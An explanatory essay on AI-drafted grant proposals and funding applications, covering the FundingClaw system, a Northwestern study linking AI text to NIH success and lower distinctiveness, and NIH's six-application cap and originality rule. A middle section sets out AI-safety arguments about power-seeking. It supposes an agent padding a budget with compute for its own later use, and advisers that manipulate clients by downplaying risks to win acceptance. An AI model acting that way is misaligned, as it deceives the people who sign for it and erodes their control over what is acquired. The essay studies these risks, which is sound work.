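# AI-drafted grant applications, regulatory filings and investor pitches, and who is responsible for the resources they win

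## What is handed over when AI writes an application for money or permission

Scientists, drug companies, reactor developers and start-ups get much of what they need by submitting documents. A grant proposal can bring in research money, a drug application can win the right to sell a medicine, and a prospectus can attract investors' capital. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of writing and can write, summarise and revise text, now draft many of these documents, but a person or institution still certifies and submits them. The signer is whoever certifies the document, regardless of who or what wrote it. All of these documents serve resource acquisition, which means gaining money, permission, equipment or influence that can serve later ends. Using LLMs this way raises the questions of who is to blame when a document turns out to be false, and whether people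 who only sign and submit still control what their institutions acquire.

### One grant application, from the call to the spending

In an invented but ordinary case, a computer scientist at an American university works on algorithms for very large networks and wants three years of funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that pays for much of the country's basic research. There are seven stages between wanting the money and making the first purchase, and AI can do some part of each.

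The first step in applying for a grant is finding a suitable call. NSF alone has more than a hundred open, and keyword alerts sort them badly. *An Agent That Reads the Federal Register So You Don't Have To* (Bader, 2026) gives the example of an alert for "graph", which brings up a call about graphical user interfaces and misses one about combinatorial scientific computing. Bader, an associate dean at New Jersey Institute of Technology, built a better system. Every Monday a script collects new calls from five agencies on the federal site grants.gov, discards the plainly irrelevant ones, and passes the rest to Claude, Anthropic's LLM, with a roster of 66 faculty members. Claude picks out anyone whose research fits and drafts an email to that person. Bader's instructions stress that usually nobody will fit. Bader reads the drafts, edits or deletes them, and presses send. Bader keeps that last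 step partly because the model lacks facts nobody has written down, such as who is on leave, or who tried the same programme before and got reviews that would take a year to address.

After finding a call for proposals, the computer scientist must decide which problem to propose and how many students, how many machines and how much money to ask for. AI can shape these choices early. *Grant Writing with AI*, a guide from MIDAS, a data-science institute at the University of Michigan, recommends that applicants use a chatbot before they write anything, to learn what a given review panel tends to value, which weaknesses its reviewers flag and how funded projects framed their significance. Applicants who follow that advice may well ask for something different than they otherwise would have.

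AI can do the most at the drafting stage. *FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a research topic into a complete proposal. It consists of several AI agents, which are systems that use LLMs to plan, make decisions and use tools in tasks with many steps (*From Language to Action*, 2025). One component extracts the sections, page limits and rules from the funder's template. Two agents, one that generates text and one that reviews it, then produce a research brief and an outline. Other agents write the case for the research, the technical plan and the account of the applicant's record, in that order. With a different template, the system can turn the same brief into a proposal to a Chinese, Japanese or European funder.

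The applicant's share in deciding what to ask for can be small. In their tests, Liu and colleagues gave the system a topic and a concise summary of it. From these, the software formulates the two to four scientific questions the project will address, its tasks, and the milestones for measuring it later. The software makes these decisions about what to ask for while drafting, so the two stages are harder to separate in a working system than on paper.

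The draft then needs checking, because LLMs sometimes present a false statement, figure or citation as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. FundingClaw does some of this checking itself. It gathers at least 60 papers before it writes the survey of the field, and its writing agents may cite only papers found in that search. It also compares the applicant's publication list with three scholarly databases. A self-review agent then scores the draft out of ten for coherence, compliance, scientific merit and feasibility, and the system revises until the score reaches eight or the permitted rounds run out. AI can also help check whether an applicant is eligible. Research-support staff at the University of Cambridge tried four commercial tools on such questions and got answers much faster than by manual search and about as reliably, according to ai@cam's *Answers at your fingertips* (2026).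 For human checking, FundingClaw offers optional pauses between stages, when the researcher can read what it has written and send back corrections in plain language.

FundingClaw's final output is a PDF, which someone must then sign and submit. At a university, this is usually an official who certifies the application on the institution's behalf. The application names the computer scientist as principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads the project. An AI agent with a login could submit the application, but the certification would still bind a person or an institution.

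Reviewers may then ask for a smaller budget or a better defence of the method, or reject the proposal with criticisms that the next version has to address. An LLM can draft these responses as readily as it drafted the proposal. A researcher who did not write the original will probably rely on it more heavily at this stage, because they never worked out the reasons behind the text.

People keep the most control over the last stage, receiving and spending the money. The award goes into the university's accounts. At Cambridge, which secured more than £580 million of research income in 2024, support staff manage live grants as part of their job. People hire the students and order the machines, though software could also place the orders if someone gave it access to the purchasing system.

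A drug company or a reactor developer goes through the same seven stages, but it receives permission rather than money, its exchange with reviewers can last far longer, and "spending" means selling the medicine or building the plant.

### Why safety researchers care who acquires resources

Institutions delegated their paperwork long before they had computers. AI safety researchers look more closely at AI-written applications for money or permission because of an argument that a capable AI system may seek resources whatever its makers built it for, since resources help with almost any goal.

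Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that, without special precautions, even a robot that only plays chess will try to acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so getting more of such resources becomes a subgoal of playing chess.

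In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring resources and staying in existence are two such aims. Bostrom calls this thesis instrumental convergence. It concerns reasons for acting and does not imply that the machine feels an urge. He gives the example of tax returns. We would not normally say that people have a drive to file them, but filing serves nearly everyone because it averts trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

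Resources include more than money. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses "power" to mean the sort of thing that is useful to agents with many different goals, which would seem to include an operating licence or a good reputation with a funder. Carlsmith is concerned with what happens when people lose control of a system that pursues power. Unlike a plane, which stops doing damage once it has crashed, such a system would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later.

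The argument has limits, and its proponents acknowledge some of them. Bostrom grants that an agent may not find resources worth pursuing if they are hard to acquire or use, and that competition with equally powerful agents complicates matters in ways nobody fully understands. The engineer Eric Drexler observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many AI systems do tasks of limited scope and duration, for which pursuing resources is a waste. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow applies decision theory to an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote resource acquisition. How widely this result applies depends on which choices the models include. Resources matter because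 they put an agent in a better position later, so a model that leaves out preparatory moves cannot show much about the pursuit of resources.

Carlsmith's argument applies to systems that make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. It excludes a system that generates an excellent business plan but does not do so to promote objectives of its own. This distinction helps classify software that writes applications. A chatbot that polishes a paragraph is clearly outside the argument. But Carlsmith also allows that a system may become a planner of the relevant sort only once somebody gives it a task, which makes an agent whose task is "get this laboratory funded" much harder to place.

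### The proposal that AI advise while people hold the resources

If the danger lies in AI systems that gather resources and act with them, an obvious precaution is to let them do neither. The best-known early version of this idea is in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explains why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend an organisation that worked on AI risk. Karnofsky contrasts two kinds of program that both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An "agent" then executes that action, while a "tool" displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and the user decides what to do. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argues that programmers can nearly always separate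 calculating an action from executing it, so they can leave out the second step.

Drexler's version, Comprehensive AI Services, covers a whole economy. AI systems would provide many services, each with a bounded task, including designing complicated machinery better than any human engineer could. People would say what they want, compare the candidate designs and decide which to build. Drexler sees no need for them to give up the large decisions either. The need for speed may force a military commander to let software steer a missile, but quality matters more than speed in strategy, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority. This forecast conflicts with Gwern's view, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that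 only advise.

The computer scientist's grant application appears to follow this scheme closely. Software designs the project and drafts the text, while people own the accounts and the laboratory, and nothing is sent out without a signature.

### Advice that is also a step in acquisition

The finished text of a grant proposal is itself the means of obtaining the money. By contrast, somebody still has to drive a route shown on a screen, and a bridge design still needs months of work by people who will notice if the numbers are wrong. The researcher receives the AI's draft as advice on a project and how to argue for it, while the funder receives the same words as a request backed by reasons. In Karnofsky's terms, only one click separates displaying the action from executing it.

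Drexler distinguishes two ways to optimise an AI system that gives advice. Suppose a client accepts a piece of advice with probability *p*, the result is worth *v* if the client accepts, and a refusal is worth nothing. A system optimised to produce results will try to raise *p* × *v*, and one way to do that is to raise *p* by playing down costs and risks or otherwise manipulating the client. A system optimised for *v* alone gains nothing by manipulation, because *v* does not depend on *p*. Drexler recommends building the second kind, but warns that competition may favour seductive advisers anyway.

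Both the signer and the funder have to accept a grant proposal. For the signer, developers could follow Drexler's advice and build software that sets out a draft's weaknesses as plainly as its strengths. They can hardly do the same for the funder, since applicants want the software to raise their chance of acceptance. FundingClaw, a mild example, revises a draft until its own reviewer gives it eight out of ten. This need not be dishonest, and human grant writers have always written for the panel. But the signer reads the same text as the panel, so prose that an AI has tuned to convince experts of a project's merit will probably also convince the signer, whose job is to look for faults.

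### For whom the AI acquires

Whether this should worry anyone depends on who the AI is acquiring resources for, and there are three distinct possibilities.

An AI may acquire resources for itself. Omohundro and Bostrom describe this case, in which a system seeks money or computing power to serve its own goal, though no person has asked for them. In the grant example, an agent would have to do something like pad the budget with computing time that the project does not need and the agent could later use.

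An AI may also acquire resources for a person who directs it. For example, a computer scientist may choose the problem, work out what staff and machines the project needs, and use the software to put the case into NSF's format. That person can explain why the budget includes a third student without consulting the application.

An AI may also acquire resources for a person who merely approves the application. Suppose the software finds the funding call, frames the scientific questions and writes the plan, and a computer scientist skims the PDF, finds it impressive and passes it on for signature. The money still goes to the university, and the AI need not have any goal beyond finishing the document, but the choice of what to pursue has come largely from the software. Such choices could add up across many laboratories and companies. Drexler notes that AI-enabled processes would collectively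 tend to advance aims like resource acquisition, much as an economy does, even if no single system had the aim, and he cautions against mistaking this for a will.

Someone who directs an AI's work on an application and someone who merely approves it leave the same records, including the signature and the account that receives the award. To tell them apart, one has to look at the earlier stages and find out who decided what to request and whether anyone who checked the request knew enough to reject it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. In its model, real authority goes to whoever has the information the decision depends on. A computer scientist who directs the software and one who merely approves its work have the same formal authority, since either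 can refuse to submit the proposal, but only the one who directs it clearly has real authority as well.

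## AI text in NIH and NSF grant proposals, and its link to winning

Learning who shaped an application requires at least seeing it as submitted, but universities keep their proposals confidential, especially the rejected ones. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses every proposal that two large American research universities submitted to NSF or to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, with a requested start date between 2021 and 2025. There were about 1,600 proposals to NSF and 4,100 to NIH, including rejected and pending ones. The team, based at Northwestern University, added the public abstracts of all awards the two agencies made nationwide over the same period, about 57,000 from NSF and 74,000 from NIH. A preprint came out in January 2026, and an expanded version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National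 Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in August.

### Estimating how much of a text comes from an AI

Nobody recorded which applicants had used ChatGPT, so the team had to infer it from their choice of words. In NIH abstracts, LLMs use "delve", "crucial", "intricate" and "pivotal" more often than people do, and plain words like "develop", "work" and "identify" less often. People also write "crucial", so a single use doesn't prove that an LLM wrote the text. But across many sentences, the frequency of the words LLMs overuse rises with the share of AI text, so one can calculate the share from the frequency.

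Suppose a certain word occurs in 1 of every 1,000 sentences by people and in 20 of every 1,000 by an LLM. In a pile of new abstracts it turns up in 3 of every 1,000 sentences. If α is the share of LLM sentences in the pile, then

0.001 × (1 − α) + 0.020 × α = 0.003

which gives α = 0.002 / 0.019, or about 10.5%.

The actual method, which Liang and colleagues developed for scientific papers, does this with a whole vocabulary at once. For NSF, the team took 6,000 abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 condense each one into bullet points and then expand the points into a text of about the original length. They did the same for NIH. They then counted how many sentences contained each word in the human versions and in the LLM versions. These counts give the probability of any new sentence under the human pattern, P, and under the LLM pattern, Q. The method treats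 each sentence as a draw from the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ and picks the value of α that makes the full set of observed sentences most probable. It assumes that words occur independently of one another, which is false but simplifies the calculation.

In all four sets of abstracts, the estimate stayed roughly flat until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023, more at NSF than at NIH. Individual abstracts from 2023 to 2025 fell into two clusters, one near zero and another around 10 to 15%. An estimate in the higher cluster could mean that an LLM wrote about one sentence in eight and a person wrote the rest, but light LLM editing of the whole abstract could shift the word counts by a similar amount.

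### Closer to earlier awards

The team then measured how far each proposal was from what the same agency had recently funded, which they call its semantic distinctiveness. They used SPECTER2, a language model built for scientific texts, to turn each abstract into a long list of numbers. These numbers work like coordinates on a map where texts on similar subjects are close together. For each abstract from 2023 to 2025, the team calculated the average distance to all the abstracts the agency had funded the year before, then ranked the results from 0 to 100 within each agency and year.

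The measure averages over all of the previous year's grants, so it mostly reflects how far a proposal's subject is from the middle of the agency's portfolio. A proposal on a common cancer would tend to rank low at NIH, however clever its method, because so many grants are on similar subjects. A proposal on an obscure parasite would tend to rank high even if another laboratory had won funding for nearly the same project the year before. The statistical models adjust for differences between 22 broad fields, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The word "originality" in the headline of Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) is therefore too strong.

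The main results compare a text with little AI involvement, at the 25th percentile of α, with one that has a lot, at the 75th. The text with more AI involvement ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness among NSF awards and about 4 points lower among NIH awards. That is a modest shift for one proposal, but an agency makes thousands of awards a year. Confidential submissions with more AI involvement were also less distinctive at both agencies, so later editing of the public abstracts cannot be the whole explanation.

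### A better chance at NIH, but not detectably at NSF

At NIH, the same step from low to high α was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* describes an earlier set of 2,649 NIH proposals from one leading university, of which 21.4% were successful. Adding 4 points to that rate would bring it to about 25%, a relative increase of nearly a fifth. If using a chatbot causes the increase, applicants could get it for the price of a subscription.

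Qian and colleagues found no statistically significant link between α and success at NSF, but with so few submissions they could easily have missed a small advantage. The analysis covers only about 1,000 NSF submissions from after ChatGPT's release, compared with about 2,500 for NIH, and the pending ones count as neither wins nor losses.

The team also examined what funded projects produced. Among NIH grants that began in 2023 or 2024, high α was associated with about 5% more papers than low α. The link was not statistically significant when they counted only papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year, or only those in the top 1%. At NSF, the team found no detectable link with the number of papers. They had national award data for NSF, so a small sample is a less likely explanation there.

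These results cover only the first year or two of each grant. Output from older grants typically peaked two to four years after the start, though grants that published a lot early also tended to publish a lot over 14 years. The data show no link between AI text and more highly cited papers, but this finding is especially uncertain. Such papers are rare, so a 5% increase in them is hard to detect, and important work may take longer than two years to finish.

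The different subjects that NIH and NSF fund don't fully explain why AI text is linked to more papers at one agency and fewer at the other. The PNAS version looks only at biomedical and clinical research, which NIH, NSF and the Department of Defense all fund. Within this field, more AI text went with more papers from NIH grants and fewer from NSF grants, and for the Department of Defense the link was indistinguishable from zero. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), an article from the team's business school, the difference in funding also held within biomedicine. The PNAS analysis covers only papers from awarded grants, so it doesn't show whether NIH and NSF reviewers respond differently to AI text on the same kind of project.

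In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian says the team can only speculate about the reasons. Qian suggests that NIH reviewers may be more willing to reward incremental projects that are sure to yield several papers, and that an LLM helps a proposal look like such a project. Counting papers may also understate the output of NSF grants, which often produce software, datasets, instruments and training.

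The study does not test whether AI-heavy proposals do better at NIH because they are more conventional. At NSF, AI-heavy proposals were also closer to earlier awards, but they were not detectably more successful. So even if conventionality helps proposals win at NIH, it does not seem to help everywhere.

### What comparing scientists with themselves rules out

Compared with other researchers, those who adopted ChatGPT early may be more ambitious about winning grants, write more proposals, or work on more fashionable subjects. A simple comparison of AI-heavy and AI-light proposals would count any benefits of these differences as effects of the software.

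Qian and colleagues deal with this by using investigator fixed effects, which compare each scientist's proposals with others by the same scientist. A stable advantage, such as a talent for writing or a famous laboratory, is present in all of a scientist's proposals and so drops out of the comparison. The models also control for field, start year and the amount of money requested. This lets the researchers test whether the same person's proposals were more conventional, or more successful, when they contained more AI text.

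The link with distinctiveness remained when the team compared scientists with themselves. The regression estimates the gap in distinctiveness rank between a text with no AI writing and one written wholly by AI. For NSF submissions, the gap was 11.3 points before this comparison and 11.9 points after it. For NIH submissions, it grew from 10.6 to 23.4 points. Part of that growth may be an artefact, because the second regression counts a proposal once for each investigator and so gives large teams more weight. But there is no sign that the link exists only because conventional scientists use chatbots more.

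Comparing people with themselves works only for people who appear more than once. This is a minor issue in the confidential data, where repeat applicants wrote about 80% of the NSF proposals and 86% of the NIH ones. It matters more for the awards, because investigators with several awards account for only 54% of those at NSF and 42% at NIH. The figures of 5 and 4 points therefore come largely from about half of the grants.

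Fixed effects also don't account for a scientist's reasons for using an LLM on one proposal and not another. A biologist might write two proposals in the same year, one for a risky new idea, which she writes herself, and one to continue a successful project, which she lets ChatGPT draft. The second will probably be closer to what NIH funded last year, may well have a better chance of being funded, and should lead to a steady run of solid papers but no standout ones. These differences would produce the whole NIH pattern even if using ChatGPT had no effect. Qian and colleagues raise the same possibility and call their results conditional correlations, not causal effects. Only random assignment could settle the matter, and these applicants chose for themselves when to use AI.

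### How far to trust the detector

Everything above depends on α, which comes from a detector whose examples of LLM text all came from one model, GPT-3.5. That was a sensible choice for 2023, when ChatGPT was by far the most popular tool among researchers, but it is less clearly suitable for proposals written with the models of 2025.

For the PNAS version, the team rebuilt the detector three times, with Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Llama 2 in place of GPT-3.5. The new estimates of α correlated strongly with the old ones, and most results were similar, but with the Gemini detector the link between AI text and lower distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. The team's explanation is that applicants in 2023 could not have used a model released later, so a detector built on it fits their texts less well. That is plausible, but the team says the same about the timing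 of Claude and reports losing the effect only with Gemini. The finding on distinctiveness looks real, though somewhat less solid than the main figures suggest.

The estimates held up better in other checks. The detector might have been picking up salesmanship, since LLMs often use words that also help to sell a project, such as "innovative". But removing 139 promotional words hardly changed the estimates, which still correlated with the originals at 0.95 or more. Removing technical terms from AI research, which have spread through many fields regardless of who does the writing, also made little difference. The results also held when the team left out short abstracts, where a few words can swing the estimate.

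A separate count supports the general rise. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) searched 221,425 abstracts of funded grants from NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's public research funder, for 68 words and phrases typical of LLMs. After ChatGPT's release, the rate of these terms rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI, while sentences and abstracts stayed about the same length. Naser also compared individual abstracts with the earlier ones that used these terms most, and estimates that at least 4 to 8% of recent NSF awards and 1 to 4% of NIH awards had substantial help from an LLM. These are minimums because heavily assisted text doesn't always stand out.

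In Naser's series, which runs into 2026, the rate at NSF and UKRI has fallen well below its peak of 2024 and 2025, while the rate at NIH has kept climbing. American scientists are unlikely to have stopped using chatbots for NSF proposals while still using them for NIH ones. Newer models may use fewer of the old giveaway words, applicants may have learned to delete "delve", or the latest records may be incomplete. Naser's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Whichever it is, a low count of giveaway words no longer shows that a person wrote the text. That is a problem for any funder that hopes to police AI use by vocabulary, including NIH, which since July 2025 has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work.

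The study also examined only abstracts, so it does not cover the research plan, the budget or the account of the applicant's record, where applicants may have used an LLM more or less. The sample is narrow because it comes from two large research universities, whose scientists have grant offices and experienced colleagues to read their drafts. At a small college without either, an LLM might make a bigger difference to the chance of winning, or applicants might trust it too much.

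### Whether the AI or the scientist chose the idea

In the PNAS version, Qian and colleagues tested whether style alone could explain the shift towards earlier awards. An LLM might make every abstract sound alike, and the software that measures distance might count similar prose as similar science. The researchers already had abstracts from 2021 and GPT-3.5 rewrites that described the same science. If style were responsible, the rewrites should be closer to the previous year's grants, but on average the two versions were almost equally far away.

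The paper concludes only that the evidence is consistent with a convergence in substance as well as surface language. The Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* states more firmly that the convergence "is happening at the level of ideas". The test does not quite show that. The team asked GPT-3.5 to condense and re-expand a finished abstract, which keeps the content in place. An applicant is more likely to ask how to make the abstract appeal to an NIH panel, as the University of Michigan's guide more or less recommends. A chatbot might then tie the project to a better-known disease, move the strangest aim to the end, or suggest leaving it out. These changes go beyond style but stop short of choosing the research question, and the distance measure would probably still register them.

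Another new test compares each proposal with those the same scientist sent to the same agency in the previous two years. If chatbots were giving people unfamiliar projects, proposals with more AI text should differ more from the scientist's earlier ones. At both agencies, the relationship was indistinguishable from zero. AI-heavy proposals are closer to what the agency usually funds, but not detectably further from what the scientist usually proposes. The most likely explanation is that people are choosing among projects they could have proposed anyway, or framing them differently. Most researchers have more ideas than time, and they were picking ones that resembled the previous year's winners before AI was available.

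None of this shows who chose the research idea, because α depends on the words in the abstract, and those are a poor guide to the idea's source. If a scientist asks an LLM for a fundable project, takes its suggestion, and writes the proposal in her own words, her α will be close to zero, although the most important decision came from the software. A colleague who has worked on a problem for years and asks an LLM to fix his English may score high, although he has delegated almost nothing. Qian and colleagues likewise used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to improve the language of their paper, and they declare full responsibility for its content. A detector might well find traces of both models in the paper, but that would be no reason to think the models chose its topic.

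Of the seven stages, the study measures drafting and provides only indirect evidence about deciding what to ask for. It therefore cannot show whether a scientist directed the software, and so kept real authority over the request, or merely approved its output.

The study's findings matter even if every scientist kept full control. Each applicant may have a good private reason to submit the safer version of a project. If many do so, the agency chooses from a narrower range of requests than before, and its awards become the past successes that the next applicants, and perhaps the next LLMs, learn from. Something similar may be happening in published research. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants*, describes an analysis of 41 million natural science papers in which scientists who used AI tools published about three times as many papers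 as others, while the range of topics across science shrank by nearly 5%. Such narrowing can happen without anyone deciding on it, and none of the people who signed the proposals could have seen it from their position.

Different evidence would be needed to measure how much LLMs decide what applicants propose. Drafts and chat histories would show whether applicants set a project's aims before or after their first prompt. A trial would be better, with some applicants allowed to use an LLM from the start and others only after writing down what they wanted to study and how much money they needed. If the first group's proposals were more similar to earlier awards than the second group's, the LLM would have influenced what applicants requested as well as how they worded it.

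## The NIH limit of six applications and its rule against AI-developed proposals

On 17 July 2025, six months before Qian and colleagues released their first results, NIH issued a notice on AI-written proposals, NOT-OD-25-132, which it also published in the Federal Register (NIH, 2025). The notice applies to applications for the receipt date of 25 September 2025 and later, and limits each principal investigator to six applications a year. Separately, NIH will not consider an application to be the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" it or any section of it.

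NIH gave the volume of applications as its main reason. It had seen PIs submit large numbers of applications, some of which AI tools may have generated, and it had evidence that such tools had enabled PIs to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. The notice refers to "Principal Investigators" in the plural but doesn't name them, give their number or present the evidence. It calls the share of applications from people who average more than six a year "relatively low" but gives no figure. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), a post explaining the policy, reports that 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. Their share of applications must have been larger, because they each submitted more than the other applicants did.

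In its notice, NIH cited only strain on reviewers, doubtful originality and the risk of misconduct. *NIH Update*, a summary for researchers at the University of California, Davis, nevertheless describes the policy as a response to "low-quality proposals". NIH would have had difficulty arguing that quality was the problem, since AI-heavy proposals seem to do slightly better there.

### Six applications a year

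The cap covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions. Each application counts towards the year in which an advisory council, the second stage of NIH review, is due to consider it. An application submitted in June 2026 therefore counts towards 2027, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026), which summarises NIH's answers to common questions. NIH counts an application once it has passed an administrative check, and still counts it if it is withdrawn after peer review. If several PIs lead a project, the application counts towards each PI's limit of six. Co-investigators and mentors can join any number of applications.

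The notice exempts training grants, whose codes begin with T, and R13 grants for conferences. NIH's later answers also exempt loan repayment programmes, R25 education grants and some requests for access to research resources. Universities have differed on whether leading one project within a large centre grant counts towards the limit. UC Davis tells its researchers that it does, but University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025), a memo that draws on NIH's answers, indicates, probably correctly, that it doesn't unless the person is also a PI on the whole application.

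The cap of six applications applies whether a PI writes them by hand or has an AI agent write them, so it is easy to enforce because NIH only has to count. When each proposal took weeks of work, scientists had to choose which ideas deserved the effort. Geraint Rees, a pro-vice-chancellor at University College London, argues in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that with agents the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero. The cap still makes scientists choose which ideas to submit, though they could ask AI to choose for them.

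The strongest complaint comes from people who need many attempts. At UC Davis, about two dozen investigators submitted more than six applications as PI in the 2025 fiscal year, and the university worries most about staff whose salaries come from grants. Resubmissions count toward the limit, so three projects that are each rejected once and resubmitted use all six applications. If each application had an independent one-in-five chance of success, a PI would win nothing 26% of the time with six attempts and 11% of the time with ten. Applications from one laboratory are not independent, so the benefit of the extra four is probably smaller, but it could still be large for someone whose job depends on the result.

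One partial reply is that the policy limits applications, not awards, so a successful PI can hold any number of grants at once. Another is UC Davis's suggestion that senior scientists consider being co-investigators on some projects, and that scientists outside the faculty could lead the projects they design. This may give credit to the people who earned it, but it also lets a large laboratory submit more than six applications by spreading them over more names.

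A different proposal would affect many more people. R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others* reports that in 2026 NIH asked for comments on limiting how many research project grants a PI may hold at once, with options from two to four. In 2025, 10.7% of PIs held three or more.

The cap on applications has not brought the total down. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 council round, when the cap was already in force. By September more than 35,000 were under review for January 2027, with the small-business applications still to come. Of 1,000 applicants, about 13 would be over the limit. If each had planned to send ten applications, the cap would remove 52, but if one in ten of the other applicants sent one more than before, that would add 99. NIH doesn't attribute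 the rise to AI, and scientists may also be applying more often because they expect fewer awards. The total might have been even higher without the cap, but a limit that affects so few people was unlikely to control it.

NIH has therefore rationed reviewers' time as well. After a lapse in government funding in autumn 2025 forced it to miss many review meetings, it cut the share of applications that most panels discuss from about half to between 30 and 35%. It has kept that change for the January 2027 round because of the volume of applications. Panels now label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", and these applications can still win funding. Three assigned reviewers write critiques of each one, but the panel no longer discusses it, so someone has one less chance to notice that a well-written plan doesn't make sense.

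NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), open for comment until 13 October 2026, proposes a further change to scoring. Panels would still score the applications they discuss, but NIH would tell applicants and its own programme staff only whether a proposal was in the top quarter, the second quarter or the undiscussed half. The stated reasons, which do not include AI, are that scores distinguish imperfectly between proposals and that staff should also weigh other priorities.

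### What "substantially developed" covers

The originality rule is more ambitious than the cap because it is meant to ensure that a person chooses the idea. It builds on an older expectation in NIH's grants policy that institutions and their research teams propose original ideas. Applicants may use AI for "limited aspects or in specific circumstances", and *Apply Responsibly* gives the purpose as reducing administrative burden. The notice says only that NIH will not regard a rule-breaking application as original, while the post adds that NIH will not consider it at all.

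If NIH detects the AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which handles misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service. At the same time, it may disallow costs, withhold future awards, suspend the grant or terminate it.

The notice doesn't define "substantially", and "developed" is also unclear, since an LLM can develop a proposal by turning a scientist's plan into prose or by supplying the plan. The rule also applies to single sections, so a PI who wrote the scientific sections alone but had a chatbot describe the laboratory's facilities might be in breach, even though NIH accepts the use of AI to reduce that kind of administrative burden.

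In May 2026, NIH (2026) and ORI staff published reminders that settle the easy cases. Researchers may use AI to edit or polish text if their institution and funder allow it. Generating a whole application with AI tools, including agents, may count as misconduct if the result has incorrect, misleading or copied content. Most real use probably falls between polishing text and generating a whole application.

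Detection has the same gap as the definition. NIH intends to use "the latest technology" to find AI-generated content, but detectors like the one Qian and colleagues used examine the wording, not the source of the idea. UC Davis advises its researchers to put the final product in their own words and to be wary of AI's suggestions in the last edit, because NIH's scan may flag them. This is sensible advice for avoiding trouble, but it would not stop an applicant from taking the idea itself from a chatbot.

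### Two borderline applications

Suppose an immunologist who finds English difficult has spent four years on one question. She writes ten pages of notes in Portuguese with her hypothesis, her experiments and what she will do if they fail. An LLM turns the notes into a complete research plan in English, and she corrects it line by line. She made every scientific decision, but the LLM wrote nearly every sentence, so a detector would probably flag the application. She has complied with the rule if "developed" refers to ideas, but she has broken it if the word refers to text, because the LLM did much more than polish her writing.

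Her colleague has run out of ideas. He gives an agent his publications and a list of recent NIH awards, asks for five projects that a panel would like, and picks the third. He then designs the experiments in detail and writes every word himself. This use is realistic. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* describes agents that use a researcher's published work and earlier successful grants to generate ideas and full applications. A detector would find nothing in his application, yet the immunologist has a much better claim to an original idea than he does.

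He could argue that the AI suggested the project and he developed it. Scientists have always taken ideas from colleagues, conference talks and funders' lists of priorities, and an idea usually changes a great deal before it becomes a workable project. This defence is stronger if he rejected four suggestions for good scientific reasons than if he took the one that sounded most fundable, but the application would look the same in both cases.

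It would be hard to find either of them guilty of misconduct, which is separate from breaking NIH's rule and has a stricter standard. ORI issued guidance on generative AI in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct*, a finding requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the field, committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and proven by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). NIH's policies help determine what counts as accepted practice, so its originality rule is relevant here too. The output of AI detectors may start an inquiry, but ORI requires other evidence to reach a finding.

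Under the guidance, even a hallucinated reference may not amount to fabrication if it appears in the background section of a grant application, because a citation there is generally not "data or results". It could in a literature review, where the references are the data. The May reminders were blunter and listed non-existent references presented as real among the things that could constitute data fabrication.

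The colleague's chat history would be the best evidence about him, but some AI tools delete chats automatically, and it is unsettled whether that would count as destroying evidence. ORI encourages universities to cover data preservation in their AI policies but doesn't require it.

### What a PI at San Francisco certifies

When the notice came out, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) told its researchers that it was still working out how to comply (*NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*). UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, last updated in June 2026, now requires every PI to certify during its internal approval process that the final application "is my own original ideas" and that AI did not substantially develop the application or any section of it.

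This gives the university a named person who has vouched for the origin of the ideas and who may be the only one able to know it. It also leaves that person to interpret a term that NIH hasn't defined, with less power than NIH to define it. The immunologist could honestly certify the first half of the statement but would have to guess about the second, while her colleague should hesitate over the first half but could reasonably certify the second.

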